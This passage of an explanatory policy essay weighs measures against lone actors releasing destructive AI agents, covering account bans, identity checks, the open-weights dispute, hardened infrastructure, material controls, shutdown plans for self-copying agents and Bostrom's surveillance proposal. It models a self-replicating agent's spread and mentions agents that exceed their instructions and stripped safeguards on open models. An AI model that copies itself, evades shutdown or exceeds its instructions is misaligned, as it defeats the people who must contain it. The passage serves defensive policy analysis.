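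Bans have a similar weakness. A specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around them, and that one person who did so went on to send chatbot-written threats from at least ten email accounts. Banning someone without reporting them to the police may also remove the only view anyone had of their plans.

Identity checks would make bans harder to evade. If a company had to confirm who was behind each account, someone in Van Rootselaar's position could not sign up again just by using another email address. The checks would also help investigators trace an agent to whoever started it. But confirming people's identities does not reveal their intentions, and many attackers have no criminal record. The checks would also be much less of a deterrent to someone who expects to die than to a thief who relies on anonymity.

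Cloud companies could also check who rents their computers. Someone who wanted to run one of the strongest open-weight models for months would probably need to rent from one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. But cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run, and a destructive agent's use of computing power could look much like an ordinary business's. Checks on large customers would also miss someone who ran a smaller, weaker model at home.

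### The dispute over open weights

A company that discovers a danger in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model the same day. If it has published the weights, it can take them down, but it can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded. Refusals, bans and reports to the police all fail once someone can run an altered copy in private. Withholding the weights of a dangerous model would therefore hinder a lone actor with a capable computer more than any other access control.

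Open weights have large benefits, though. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patients' records to an AI company. Researchers can study and alter the model's inner workings, which much safety research requires. Small firms and countries without a leading AI company can build on it, and no single company or government can decide who may use it. Defenders can run it on networks they don't want to connect to an outside service.

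Supporters of open weights argue that we should judge a release by the danger it adds to what already exists. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, another company would have protected hardly anyone by withholding a weaker model. This argument is good for models weaker than those already available, but it doesn't apply to the first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability. Open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, and defenders can use that time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same abilities in private.

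A broader objection is that controls burden many people to stop very few. If one adult in 10 million would release a destructive agent, a restriction on everyone affects 9,999,999 other people for each one it might stop. Airport security is just as lopsided and most people accept it, so the ratio alone doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on how heavy the burden is and how much harm one person could do. Stopping a few bombers, who could use a library instead, wouldn't justify giving up all the benefits of open models, but withholding a model would be easy to justify if it could help one person kill a billion people.

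No public evidence shows that a current open-weight model could do that. But a mistaken release is permanent, while a company can still publish a model it wrongly withheld. It therefore makes sense to test a model more strictly before publishing its weights than before offering it on a company's servers, and to assume in those tests that someone will remove its safeguards. Developers can also leave material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, which is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. This would help less against hacking, because the same knowledge makes a model good at ordinary programming. One country's restrictions would achieve little if companies elsewhere kept publishing equally capable models.

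### Limiting the damage

Defences that work after an attack begins don't require predicting who the attacker will be. Hospitals, power companies and water systems can repair known flaws quickly, separate their machinery from office networks and keep staff who can run equipment by hand. These measures work against criminals, hostile states and agents that exceed their instructions, as well as a deliberate release. AISI's hardened test network had nobody watching for intruders, and defenders who could isolate a computer at the first sign of intrusion would have made the network much harder to take over.

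Controls on dangerous materials work against both people and agents, because an agent can't make a chemical or a pathogen out of software. Sellers can question large orders of chemicals used in explosives. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. These controls would hinder a small group like R.I.S.E. or Aum far more than a scientist who already works with the material, such as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and vaccines would help even if an attacker got past every control, and would also save lives in natural epidemics.

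Stopping a released agent is less familiar work. If the agent has copied itself, shutting down one copy won't stop the others. Cloud companies, AI developers and governments would have to find the copies, cut off the accounts and payments they rely on, and fix the flaws that let them spread. They would have to share information within hours, so they need to agree beforehand who calls whom and who may order a shutdown. If the agent runs on a model hosted by a company, the company can cut off the agent's access.

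In the earlier example of a spreading agent, 100 copies became about 14,000 in a year because 40 percent of copies reproduced each week and only 30 percent were removed. If better coordination then raised weekly removals to 45 percent, the total would shrink by 5 percent a week and fall to about 1,000 after another year. Containing the agent would be far easier if the faster removals began in the fifth week, when there were still fewer than 150 copies. In an emergency, governments could also disconnect whole data centres or parts of the internet, but hospitals and food suppliers depend on the same networks, so a hasty shutdown could itself kill people.

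The table gives a rough judgement of which actors each measure would stop.

| Measure | Most likely to stop | Most likely to miss | Does it work against other weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Attention-seekers and groups that recruit | A loner who tells nobody | Yes, all of them |
| Reports by AI companies | People who describe their plans to a hosted chatbot | Users of open-weight models | Yes, if the user discusses them |
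| Refusals and bans | Impulsive or unskilled people | Persistent, trained users | Partly, by withholding advice |
| Identity checks | People who need anonymity or a new account | First-time attackers | Yes, if sellers of materials use them too |
| Withholding model weights | Loners with their own computers | People who use models already published | Partly, by withholding advice |
| Hardened infrastructure | Anyone attacking by computer, including by accident | People using guns, bombs or germs | Only against cyberattacks |
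| Controls on materials | Small groups, and agents that need supplies | Insiders, and attacks entirely by computer | Yes, except those made from everyday items |
| Shutdown plans | Any releaser, even one who has died | An agent that does its damage quickly | Only against self-spreading software |

A patient loner who tells nobody and runs an open-weight model at home could avoid most of these measures until the agent began causing harm. Today that person would probably fail anyway, because no known agent could kill on a large scale.

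### Bostrom's case for extreme surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argued that some future technology might let one person or a small group devastate civilisation using means that nobody could keep scarce. Nobody can uninvent a technology once the knowledge has spread, and threats of punishment don't stop the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Civilisation would then survive only if the authorities could intercept practically every attempt.

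In the earlier example, 300 willing and able people each have a 1 percent chance of trying in a given year. If every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it, stopping 90 percent of attempts would still leave about a 26 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. To bring that down to 1 percent, the police would have to stop about 997 of every 1,000 attempts.

Ordinary police work falls far short of that, so Bostrom described a system that might achieve it. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly send recordings to computers, where AI would look for forbidden activity. It would pass suspicious scenes to human officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global income. The system would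 also need some form of effective global government, since a single country that refused to take part could shelter an attacker.

Bostrom did not recommend building such a system now. He acknowledged that it could entrench a tyranny, and his argument depends on a technology that may never exist. The argument is hard to fault if all its conditions hold, but they are strong conditions. The last one, that no narrower measure would work, is the easiest to doubt. If an attack required a scarce material, a large computer or a particular kind of laboratory, inspectors could monitor those and leave everyone else alone.

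The civil-liberties reply is that such surveillance could be as dangerous as the threat it is meant to prevent. A government that could see everything could crush every opponent, perhaps permanently, and a world under unbreakable tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. The system would also depend on its staff, some of whom might belong to the residual. Even a low error rate would produce a huge number of false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, officers would have to deal with about 8 million of them daily.

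Milder forms of monitoring raise the same concerns to a lesser degree. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's review of its digital safety bill, lists free expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. Reading everyone's private conversations requires much stronger evidence of danger than checking large orders of explosive chemicals. Better defences for hospitals and power grids need the least justification, because they intrude on hardly anyone and would be worth having even if no omnicidal person ever released an agent.
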